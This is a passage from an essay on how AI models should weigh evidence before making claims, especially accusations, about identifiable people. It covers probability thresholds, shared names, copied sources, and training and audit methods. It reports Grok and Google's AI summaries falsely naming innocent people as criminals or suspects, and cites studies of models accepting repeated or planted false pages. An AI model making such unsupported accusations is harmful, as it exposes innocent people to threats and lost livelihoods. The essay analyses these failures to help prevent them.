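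If errors are as harmful as in the lender's case, the threshold is 90%, so the model should not say that the user's dentist was suspended. The probability is close to the threshold, and almost any further matching identifier would raise it above 90%. If the notice gives a middle initial that matches, and only one in ten of the other dentists would share it, the odds rise to 200 to 3 and the probability to 98.5%.

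A registration number would settle the question. Regulators usually give each dentist a unique number, which both the notice and the register should show. The model can ask for the number or find it by looking up the dentist's practice in the register.

The model could also improve on the one-in-twenty figure by looking up where the other three dentists work. If none of them has worked in Leeds, the match is nearly conclusive. If one of them works there too, the probability that the match is correct drops to about 50%, because the town fits both dentists.

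The probability also depends on counting every candidate. If the regulator removed a fifth Helen Price from the register, perhaps because of this case, a search of current dentists won't find her. Including her makes the odds 20 to 4 and lowers the probability to 83%. A dentist may also share both her name and her practice with her mother, and then a matching address wouldn't distinguish them.

Even if the notice is certainly about the dentist, the claim could be false. She may have appealed successfully, or the model may have misread a warning as a suspension. If there is a 98.5% chance that the notice is about her and an independent 97% chance that the suspension still stands, there is about a 95.5% chance that both are true.

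### Many claims in one answer

A threshold that works well for one claim can produce an unreliable biography. If an answer contains twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36% (0.95^20). For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would need to be about 99.7% likely to be true.

Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they add that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. When the claims are about people, it also matters which claims are false. If an answer contains nineteen harmless details and one accusation, only the accusation should have to meet the high threshold. If three independent accusations are each 95% likely to be true, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false, so a developer may want to require stronger evidence when an answer contains several.

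The claims in a biography are rarely independent. If the model has found the wrong Helen Price, it may get her university, employer and suspension all wrong. If each of twenty claims has a 5% chance of being false, the average number of false claims is one, whether or not the claims are independent. In the extreme case where all twenty are true or all are false, there is only a 5% chance of any error, but an error would mean the whole biography describes somebody else.

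### When a high probability is not enough

Bolinger's examples of the spectators and the town's buses showed that a high probability can be poor grounds for blaming someone. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) explains that the bus case is a famous problem in evidence law. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, yet many people feel that a court should not hold a company liable just because it runs most of the buses.

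It is difficult to say exactly why people are reluctant to accept the statistical figure. A judge might reply that their confidence doesn't have to equal it. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) objects that this reply doesn't explain the reluctance.

One common explanation is that the statistic would have been the same if the company were innocent, because it would still run most of the buses. An eyewitness who read the company's name on the bus would probably have read a different name if another firm's bus had caused the accident. Eyewitnesses can make mistakes, but their evidence still depends on what happened.

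This distinction matters in the dentist's case, where the model is at 87%, just short of the threshold. Suppose it finds that suspended dentists are often near retirement, more so than other dentists, and that the user's dentist is near retirement. If this makes her 1.5 times as likely as her namesakes to be the one in the notice, the odds rise to 10 to 1 and the probability to 91%. The model would now be allowed to accuse her because of her age, although she would be the same age if she had never been disciplined and the model has learned nothing about what she did.

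A matching town is better evidence, because a notice about one of the others would probably have named a different town. A matching registration number is better still, because a notice would almost certainly not include her number unless the regulator had acted against her.

Evidence that depends on a person's conduct is different from evidence that only describes people like them, even though all evidence is statistical in the end. Witnesses are sometimes wrong, and clerks occasionally type the wrong registration number, but a rule can still use this difference without settling the philosophical question.

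A model should therefore make a serious accusation only if a source accuses a specific person and the probability that the claim is true of the person the user means is above the threshold. A confidence score can't replace the source, since it may partly reflect what is usual in similar texts. Requiring a source will sometimes block a true claim, but if the user can check elsewhere, that harm is usually small compared with the harm of letting a model accuse people because they resemble offenders.

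### People who share a name

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, lost a concert in December 2025 because he was mistaken for another man. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation had read online that he had convictions related to internet luring and sexual assault. Google's AI summary had mixed up his biography with that of a man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. MacIsaac told The Canadian Press (2025) that the summary also wrongly described him as being on the national sex offender registry. Google and the First Nation apologised.

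Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case in July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). He has won a Juno, Canada's main music award, yet the people who were about to host him believed the summary. This is some evidence that readers can miss mistakes about moderately famous people, which weakens one argument for lowering the threshold much for them.

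Checking facts one at a time doesn't catch a biography that merges people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 subjects. They gave several language models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography with citations. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year was right for a swimmer of that name, and the death year was right for another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. The biography scored 100% on a standard accuracy measure that checks whether each fact is supported separately.

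Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter measure that requires every fact given about an apparent individual to be true of the same real person. Under this measure, the score for a biography of John Hemming that combined three men fell from 100% to 71%. When people graded the biographies, the stricter measure reduced the scores of two open models by 8% to 16%. Those models are now old, but a widely used product was still making the same mistake in MacIsaac's case almost two years later. An answer about Helen Price could correctly cite one page for her degree, another for her practice and a third for a suspension, and still be false because the third page is about someone else.

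Asking a second model to confirm the match may not help. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on whether pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. For seven pairs, both models answered yes with at least 80% confidence. Six of those matches were correct, but the seventh pair were two researchers with different given names and many of the same co-authors. Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows how a shared workplace can mislead two models in the same way.

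Matching a record to a person is difficult because most records identify people by name, often without a persistent identifier (*LEAD*, 2025). A model should look for details that are unlikely to match by chance, such as a full date of birth or a registration number, and should stop if any detail conflicts. If the notice gives a year of qualification and the user's dentist qualified ten years later, the matching town no longer matters much.

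The model also has to work out who the person is before judging how prominent they are. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), which examines Google search data, notes that a common full name can pass a popularity test even if nobody with that name is famous. Similarly, a plumber called Michael Jordan isn't a public figure just because millions of people search for that name.

### Many pages repeating one rumour

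Independent reports can add up to strong evidence, but copies add almost nothing. Suppose an accusation starts with a 10% chance of being true, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 31%, and three independent reports raise it to 88%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 31%.

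*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. It used claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports they were given. Meta's small Llama 3.2 model accepted 6% of the false claims after a single report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. All the models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the additional reports made them more likely to accept claims without making them more accurate.

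A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when it was told where the reports came from. It accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical copies, but none when a note identified the copies as reprints of one wire story. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every false claim, and still accepted 36% when told that the reports were rewrites of one story. Newer models may well do better, but a rumour on the web rarely comes with such a note. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet.

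A single misleading page is sometimes enough to make an AI model adopt a false conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search many pages and write a report, in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They found that misleading documents after the first had limited influence on whether the agents adopted a false conclusion. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to answer 100 questions by combining records such as supplier directories and delivery logs. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking page that directly stated a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 82% correct to 16%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96% to 26%.

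The agents often found the records that refuted the false page and still repeated its answer. Telling them to verify claims helped but did not solve the problem. The questions were about business records, but a similar conflict could easily arise over a person. A blog post might state that Helen Price lost her licence, while the register shows only that she has held one continuously since 1998. The model has to compare the two to see that the post is wrong, so it should open the official record even if another page seems to have answered the question.

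A page that was accurate when published can also mislead once it is out of date. A newspaper may report that police have charged a man but never report that prosecutors later dropped the charge. Ten websites that copied the story will then still describe him as facing trial. If a quarter of charges for the offence end without a conviction, even a perfectly reliable report of the charge supports at most a 75% probability that he was convicted.

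### A wrong name after a shooting

These problems are worse just after a violent event, when many people want a name and reliable sources don't yet have one. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. An account impersonating a television station in Reno, Nevada, then falsely named Michael Mallinson as the killer and posted his photograph, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarised.

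When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that Mallinson was "the alleged suspect" and a registered Democrat from Utah, citing "verified reports" from CNN, The New York Times and Fox News. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) found that none of the three had reported this. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and had been there at the time. According to a fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, he learned of the accusation when his daughter called in a panic and told him to delete his social media accounts.

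CBS News identified ten Grok posts that named the wrong person before the authorities named the actual suspect. Grok later posted that it had been wrong, but by then the wrong name and face were circulating on X. Google's AI Overview separately misidentified a bystander who had asked Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for.

The formula gives a very high threshold here. Most people asking for a suspect's name lose little by waiting for the police to announce it, so *b* and *w* are small. A false answer can expose an innocent person to threats from thousands of strangers, so *c* is far larger. If *b* + *w* is 1 and *c* is 999, the threshold is 99.9%. Social media posts can't meet it, however many there are, and Grok's answer seems to have depended on a single fake account. A model should wait to name a suspect until it can read a police statement or a news report that cites one.

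A correct name doesn't make the rest of an answer reliable. Tuquero (2025) reports in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* that, after a shooting in Idaho in June 2025, Grok made up details about the man authorities suspected. A national check of adult records found no previous criminal record for him.

Praise can also go to the wrong person. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok repeatedly credited a non-existent man with disarming one of the gunmen, according to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*. The man who did it was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shopkeeper. A rule that covered only accusations would miss this error, so a simpler rule is for models to treat every identification as unconfirmed in the first hours after an attack.

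### What to say when the evidence falls short

A model that can't confirm an accusation can still reply in several useful ways, each with different risks. In Helen Price's case, it has an 87% match, which is below the 90% threshold.

Asking which person the user means is often the best first step, because one more detail may be enough to identify them. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers a named expert's public work, searches to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses from a list, or the program stops if no user is present. A chatbot could ask, "Several dentists have that name. Do you know her registration number or the address of her practice?" It should not add that one of them was suspended, because the user would suspect their own dentist.

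Asking which person the user means every time would be tiresome. *AmbigDocs* (2024) notes that when a name usually refers to one person, answering about that person can be more useful than abstaining. This is sensible for a question about a film star's birthplace, especially if the answer makes clear which person it describes. Before answering a question about someone's suspension, however, the model should know whom the user means.

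The model can also give the part of the answer it has confirmed, such as that the dentist practises in Leeds and is currently on the register. But the user may take silence about discipline to mean she has a clean record, so the model should add what it doesn't know, in words that would suit any dentist: "I can't confirm whether she has a disciplinary record."

This reply is much more useful if it directs the user to an official register, which may settle the question within minutes. The model should explain what the register covers, because some regulators remove old sanctions after a few years. It should also open the page before giving the page's address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited, and research agents invented 10.7%.

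Attributing a claim to its source helps in some cases and does damage in others. "The regulator suspended her in May 2021" is a claim about what the regulator did. A notice with the right registration number supports it well, and the user can decide how much to trust the regulator. But attribution doesn't help if the doubt is about whom the source describes. "A notice says that a Helen Price in Leeds was suspended" is literally true, but the user will still conclude that it was probably their dentist. Similarly, "Posts on X name Michael Mallinson as the killer" would have been literally true but could still have led users to suspect him.

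For Helen Price, the best reply combines several of these. The model can tell the user that several dentists share the name, that it can't confirm whether this one has a disciplinary record, and that searching the register by registration number will show any current restrictions. A patient who does this will find out if their dentist is suspended, without harming a dentist who only shares a name with the one in the notice.

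Mentioning the suspension with the hedge "this may not be the same person" can require as much evidence as stating it plainly. The hedge makes the reader less likely to believe a false accusation, but also less likely to act on a true one. If it halves *c*, *b* and *w*, their ratio stays the same and so does the threshold, so an accusation too weak to state plainly is still too weak to include. The hedge lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm proportionally more than the benefit, for instance by getting the reader to check a register before doing anything else.

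Many readers won't check whether a hedged accusation is true. The users who asked Grok about Mallinson had already seen the rumour, and a reply that called him "the alleged suspect" still seemed to confirm it. An employer choosing between ten applicants doesn't need to believe an accusation against one of them to reject that person, because a small doubt is enough when there are no doubts about the other nine. People who repeat the story may also leave out the hedge, so the next person hears a plain accusation.

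## Training a model to follow the rule

The simplest way to make a model apply an evidence threshold is to state it in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. This requires no training, and a developer can change the number at any time. In tests, though, the number itself has had little effect on smaller models, and leading models have followed it poorly.

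### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models, one from each of three post-training stages in four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from very popular to very obscure. Each question had a note after it with a threshold and an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right was lower. Abstaining earned a fraction of a correct answer's score equal to the threshold, such as three-quarters at 75%, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

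To follow such a rule, a model must be able to abstain, must form a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and must compare that estimate with the threshold. A model can abstain often without doing the last two.

Moon made abstention clearly available by adding a line that told the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". At a 75% threshold, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A different line, which gave no threshold and told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, produced 55% abstention.

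With the "I abstain" line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, so the rate had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions when given the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, one checkpoint was also inconsistent on 40% of the questions. It declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, or switched back and forth, which no fixed estimate of its own accuracy could justify.

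Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Even a fairly gradual response to the threshold would have scored about 0.2. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but raising the threshold changed its abstention rate on real questions by only 3.4 points.

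Leading models follow this kind of instruction better, but still not well enough. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of their paper on why models hallucinate. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

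Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer to questions on maths, medicine and science. The warning had almost no effect, and the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more, perhaps because they were newer or because the questions were about obscure facts.

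Developers have made abstention common in some current models, but Moon's results show why frequent abstention isn't enough to follow the graded rule. A prompt that requires 99% confidence before stating that someone has a criminal conviction, and 75% before stating their job title, might make a model more cautious about both claims or about neither.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

Models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, corrected using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

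GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information.

Nobody chose the 77% threshold, which came from GPT-4o's training and from a prompt that warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o also shifted gradually from declining to answering as its confidence rose. The fitted curve implies that it would still answer about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence was only 57%. If it treated accusations the same way, it would make many weak ones.

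To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

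GPT-4o abstained more when the researchers stated a higher confidence threshold, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even if the instruction required only about 46% confidence. The same prompt barely affected Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a 100% threshold. These models have a confidence signal that affects their behaviour, but training would have to make them switch from abstaining to answering more sharply and at the right confidence level.

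### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the replies a developer wants. To teach a model to abstain, the developer first asks it many questions with known answers and grades its replies. The developer then builds the training examples by keeping the correct replies and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". The examples should reflect what this model knows, because a model trained on examples based on another model's replies may learn to withhold answers it knows or guess at ones it doesn't.

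Moon cites several 2024 papers that used fine-tuning to teach models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. But sorting questions by whether the model answers them correctly teaches it only one level of caution, and the graded rule needs several. Moon therefore trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions, repeating each one with different thresholds. The training examples gave an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the stated threshold. Only the 50% and 90% thresholds required a choice between answering and declining.

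The trained model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold and almost none at 90%. Its training did not include the 30% or 75% thresholds. At 30%, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered 1% and withheld about 94% of the correct answers whose probability met the threshold. A version that Moon trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At 75%, it still scored no better than a model that always abstained.

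The training stopped working when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%. The version with four thresholds failed the same way. If this happened with the graded rule, a user could get an unsupported accusation just by asking for a short answer.

Moon also trained a copy of OLMo 3 on another model's estimates of which questions it could answer, and this copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the one trained on OLMo 3's own estimates. OLMo 3 had apparently learned which questions are generally hard, rather than which ones it could answer. Qwen2.5-7B, however, did benefit from training on its own estimates, and it did better than always abstaining at the 75% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training.

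A model could take a similar shortcut with claims about people by abstaining whenever it doesn't recognize a name. This would prevent many false accusations, but the model would also withhold facts about private people that a search had just confirmed.

### Penalising wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Under the threshold formula, the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10.

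Researchers trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

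They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems.

| Penalty | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 prevented about five wrong answers per hundred questions and lost only about one correct answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented three or four more wrong answers but lost about 25 correct ones. That loss is too large for questions about job titles but might be reasonable for questions about criminal convictions.

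Each row of the table is a different model, but a chatbot following the graded rule must apply different thresholds to different claims, often in the same answer. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model with a penalty that was stated in the prompt and varied by question. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty did slightly better overall, which suggests that the model trained with varying penalties mostly treated the changes as noise.

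Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model's refusal rate barely depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero.

Even training a separate model for each threshold doesn't always give a developer fine control. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a preliminary test of five models, each trained with a different reward for abstaining. The rewards implied thresholds of 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The first model answered almost everything, the second abstained far more, and the other three behaved much like the second.

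A trained refusal may also disappear if the user asks again. Mohamadi and colleagues used this to get more correct answers, repeating a puzzle whenever the model abstained, for up to 64 attempts. For the model trained with a penalty of 1, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong or malformed answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%. A user who keeps pressing "try again" on a question about a neighbour's criminal record does the same thing, so a developer should make the model keep withholding an accusation across attempts unless new evidence turns up.

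### How a penalty can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how penalties for wrong answers can train a model to abstain on every question. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 60% of the time, gaining 1 point for each correct answer and losing 9 for each error. Its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3. Abstaining scores 0, so training makes abstention more likely. The same parameters affect all questions, so the model also starts to abstain on questions it could answer well.

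As the model answers less often, it gets fewer chances to learn that some answers earn points. If *a* is the probability that it answers, the learning signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a second penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back. But Che and colleagues prove that the same factor also weakens this pull.

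A developer watching the average score could miss the problem, because the score rises from −3 towards 0 as the model stops answering. The proof covers a simplified model, but in experiments with a real model of 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty took less than ten training steps to stop it answering questions it could still solve. A larger model eventually recovered, but in only a single run.

The risk arises when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. Training only on questions about private people would be an extreme case, because a model without search can answer almost none of them and the thresholds for accusations are very high.

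The size of the penalty can also stop mattering. A common training method, GRPO, compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same question and divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If one reply in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division makes a loss of 99 points count the same as a loss of 1. A correct answer is then rewarded as strongly as a wrong one is penalised, so a developer who sets a penalty meant to require 99% confidence could unknowingly train the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

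### Training the confidence instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. The developer then applies the threshold only when the model is in use. Wu and colleagues had already used this approach. If the model reports a confidence of *p*, it earns 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. When its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

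2pq − p²

which is highest when *p* = *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it reports 70%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems. On a set of very hard problems, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The trained model also solved 39.5% of these problems, slightly more than a copy trained only to be correct.

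The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the trained model got about 6% right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 82 percentage points to 46, which is still far too large to rely on its confidence when deciding whether to accuse someone. A model often knows just as little about private people, so training on confidence should include questions about them.

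The graded rule also needs a confidence figure for each claim. Wu and colleagues trained models to provide these figures by grading only the final answer. In one version, they treated the lowest figure as the confidence in the whole answer, which encouraged the model to identify its weakest step. Using the lowest figure distinguished right claims from wrong ones better than multiplying the figures together. The model then highlighted doubtful claims instead of removing them. Highlighting may be suitable for a maths solution, but an accusation can still lead to someone losing their job even if it is highlighted as doubtful.

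Mohamadi and colleagues found that their separately trained models beat a confidence-trained one whenever errors carried a penalty, especially when the penalty was high. This is a serious objection to the confidence method, because grave accusations should carry the highest penalties. Still, confidence training seems the better starting point for the graded rule, because one model can work at every threshold. A developer could use a second model, trained with a high penalty, to check only the gravest claims.

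### Training on a written specification

A model also has to recognise which claims are harmful and which concern a public role. These are judgments about meaning, and a developer can teach them from a written rule:

1. Write the rule, with examples of difficult cases.
2. Have a model generate thousands of conversations in which the rule matters, such as questions about a dentist, a councillor or a former partner.
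3. Give the model the rule and have it write replies to these conversations.
4. Have a second model grade the replies against the rule, and keep the best.
5. Fine-tune the model on those replies with the rule removed from the prompt, so that it learns to follow the rule unprompted.

The developer can then use the grader's scores for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method also trains a model to reason about the text of its rules before it answers.

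OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target for training. The specification includes a few examples close to a decision boundary, usually with both a good and a bad reply. According to OpenAI, deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution", because training can't cover every situation and a model may give the right reply for the wrong reason. OpenAI also says that safety limits and well-calibrated uncertainty often require different training methods.

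For claims about people, the grader's main weakness is that it sees only text. If a reply states that a court convicted a man in 2019, the grader can't verify this unless the conversation includes the evidence. Without evidence, it may reward replies that merely sound careful. The generated conversations should therefore contain search results or documents, and the grader should be given a list of the claims they support.

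### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check its draft before the user sees it. A separate program, which could itself use a language model, would:

1. split the draft into claims and pick out those about identifiable people, including accusations that the draft only implies;
2. grade how harmful each claim is and whether it concerns a public role;
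3. check that a source contains the claim and is about the right person;
4. estimate the probability that the claim is true and compare it with the threshold;
5. remove the claims that fall short, and reword the rest so that the gap doesn't hint at an accusation.

The developer could change a threshold without retraining and keep a record of what the program removed and why. The program would need the user's question as well as the draft, or it might delete an invented crime from a novel or a user's own account from a letter. It would also slow answers, and it might miss some accusations.

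Moon tested a much simpler version on the 12 checkpoints. After a model answered, Moon asked it in a new chat whether that answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "true". Moon then used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a chance of being right. The answer was kept only if this chance was above the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers kept, as it could when the models decided for themselves.

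| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Those results relied on a conversion set with known answers to the same questions. When Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the filter did worse at the 75% threshold than either always abstaining or the "I abstain" line. Going from PopQA to TriviaQA made the filter too cautious instead of too lenient, probably because PopQA has more questions about obscure subjects, so an answer with the same self-assessment is less likely to be right there.

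A filter calibrated on celebrities could likewise let through too many false claims about private people. The developer needs to calibrate it on claims about private people, and on many of them if the threshold is high, because at 99% a sample of 100 claims would contain only about one error. Using the model's raw self-assessments without calibrating them would be worse still. When Moon applied a 75% threshold to OLMo 3's raw self-assessments, the result was far worse than always abstaining.

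Another possible check is to compare two answers to the same question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, judge whether the answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, this check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It should catch details that a model invents differently each time, such as the three different titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation. It is less likely to catch a model that repeatedly confuses two people with the same name, so it can't replace checking the source.

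### A proposed training set

A training set for the graded rule could consist of matched questions that differ in only one respect. No published experiment appears to have tested this proposal.

Most of the cases would involve invented people and include documents for the model to read, so that the developer knows which claims are true and can control the strength of the evidence. For example, the developer could write 1,000 cases in which a record matches a person's name and town, and make the match correct in 900 of them. A well-calibrated model should then learn to report 90% confidence in such matches.

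The table shows one set of matched cases in which a curious user asks about a person and the model has found a record. The assumed thresholds are 75% for a job title, 99% for a private person's fraud conviction and 95% for a minister's conviction for fraud in office.

| Person | Claim | Chance that it is true | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Job title | 90% | State it |
| Baker | Fraud conviction | 90% | Leave it out and say where to check |
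| Baker | Fraud conviction | 97% | Leave it out and say where to check |
| Minister | Conviction for fraud in office | 97% | State it with the source |
| Baker | Fraud conviction | 99.5% | State it with the source |

The first two rows differ only in harm. The third and fourth differ in the person's public role, and a developer who sets thresholds by harm alone would give both rows the same reply. The last row keeps the model from learning that it should never mention a private person's conviction.

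At least half the training cases about private people should be answerable. A user might ask for a runner's time when the race results are in the search results, or whether an electrician is licensed when the official register lists her. Each name should appear in both answerable and unanswerable cases, and should belong to a private person, such as a baker, in some cases and a public figure, such as a minister, in others. An unfamiliar name would then give no clue to the right reply, so the model would have to use the evidence. Scoring needless omissions as errors would further encourage this.

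Moon's experiment with brief replies is a reason to vary the wording of the prompts too. The same case should appear with requests for a short answer, a list or a best guess, and with a user who asks again after a refusal. The developer should keep some wordings and some kinds of harm, such as all claims about health, out of training and use them to test whether the model has learned the general rule.

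If the developer also puts thresholds in the training prompts, a control used in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) would help show whether the reward needs to match them. One group of models is trained on prompts with varying thresholds, but its reward is always calculated for a threshold of 75%. If those models follow the stated thresholds as well as models trained with a matching reward, the matching reward has added nothing.

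The largest uncertainty is whether lessons from invented people would carry over to real ones. A real baker, unlike one who exists only in the documents, may share a name with someone in the model's training data, and what the model learned about that person may conflict with the evidence it is given. Including real people who have agreed to take part and can confirm which claims are true would test this directly. It is also unclear whether results from small models answering trivia and maths questions apply to the much larger models now in use, which usually search the web before answering questions about people.

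## Auditing whether a model follows the rule

After training, a developer needs to check how the model treats people and claims that were not in its training data. At least one team already tests its models for defamation of private people before releasing them. That team makes Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the two newest models.

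### The Apertus test

The test assumes an ordinary user who looks up a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and damaging, as in Holmen's case.

The team used a two-stage prompt to lead the models towards a lawsuit that had never happened, then checked whether the models went along with it. They also looked for biographies that had enough correct detail to identify a private person but made false claims about that person's life. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because many people in Switzerland use it, it has a different alphabet, and there is comparatively little Serbian text to train on.

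The answers varied a lot with the language and the name. In the vast majority of cases, the models declined to write the biography. The biographies they did write either carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The team released the models anyway because they did better than other widely used open models.

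The models also did worse in Serbian on other tests, where they warned users about harmful health advice less reliably and refused fewer requests about weapons. The problem therefore probably comes from safety training carrying over poorly to languages with little data, rather than from anything specific to defamation. A developer has to run the audit in every language it supports, because good results in English are weak evidence of good results in the others.

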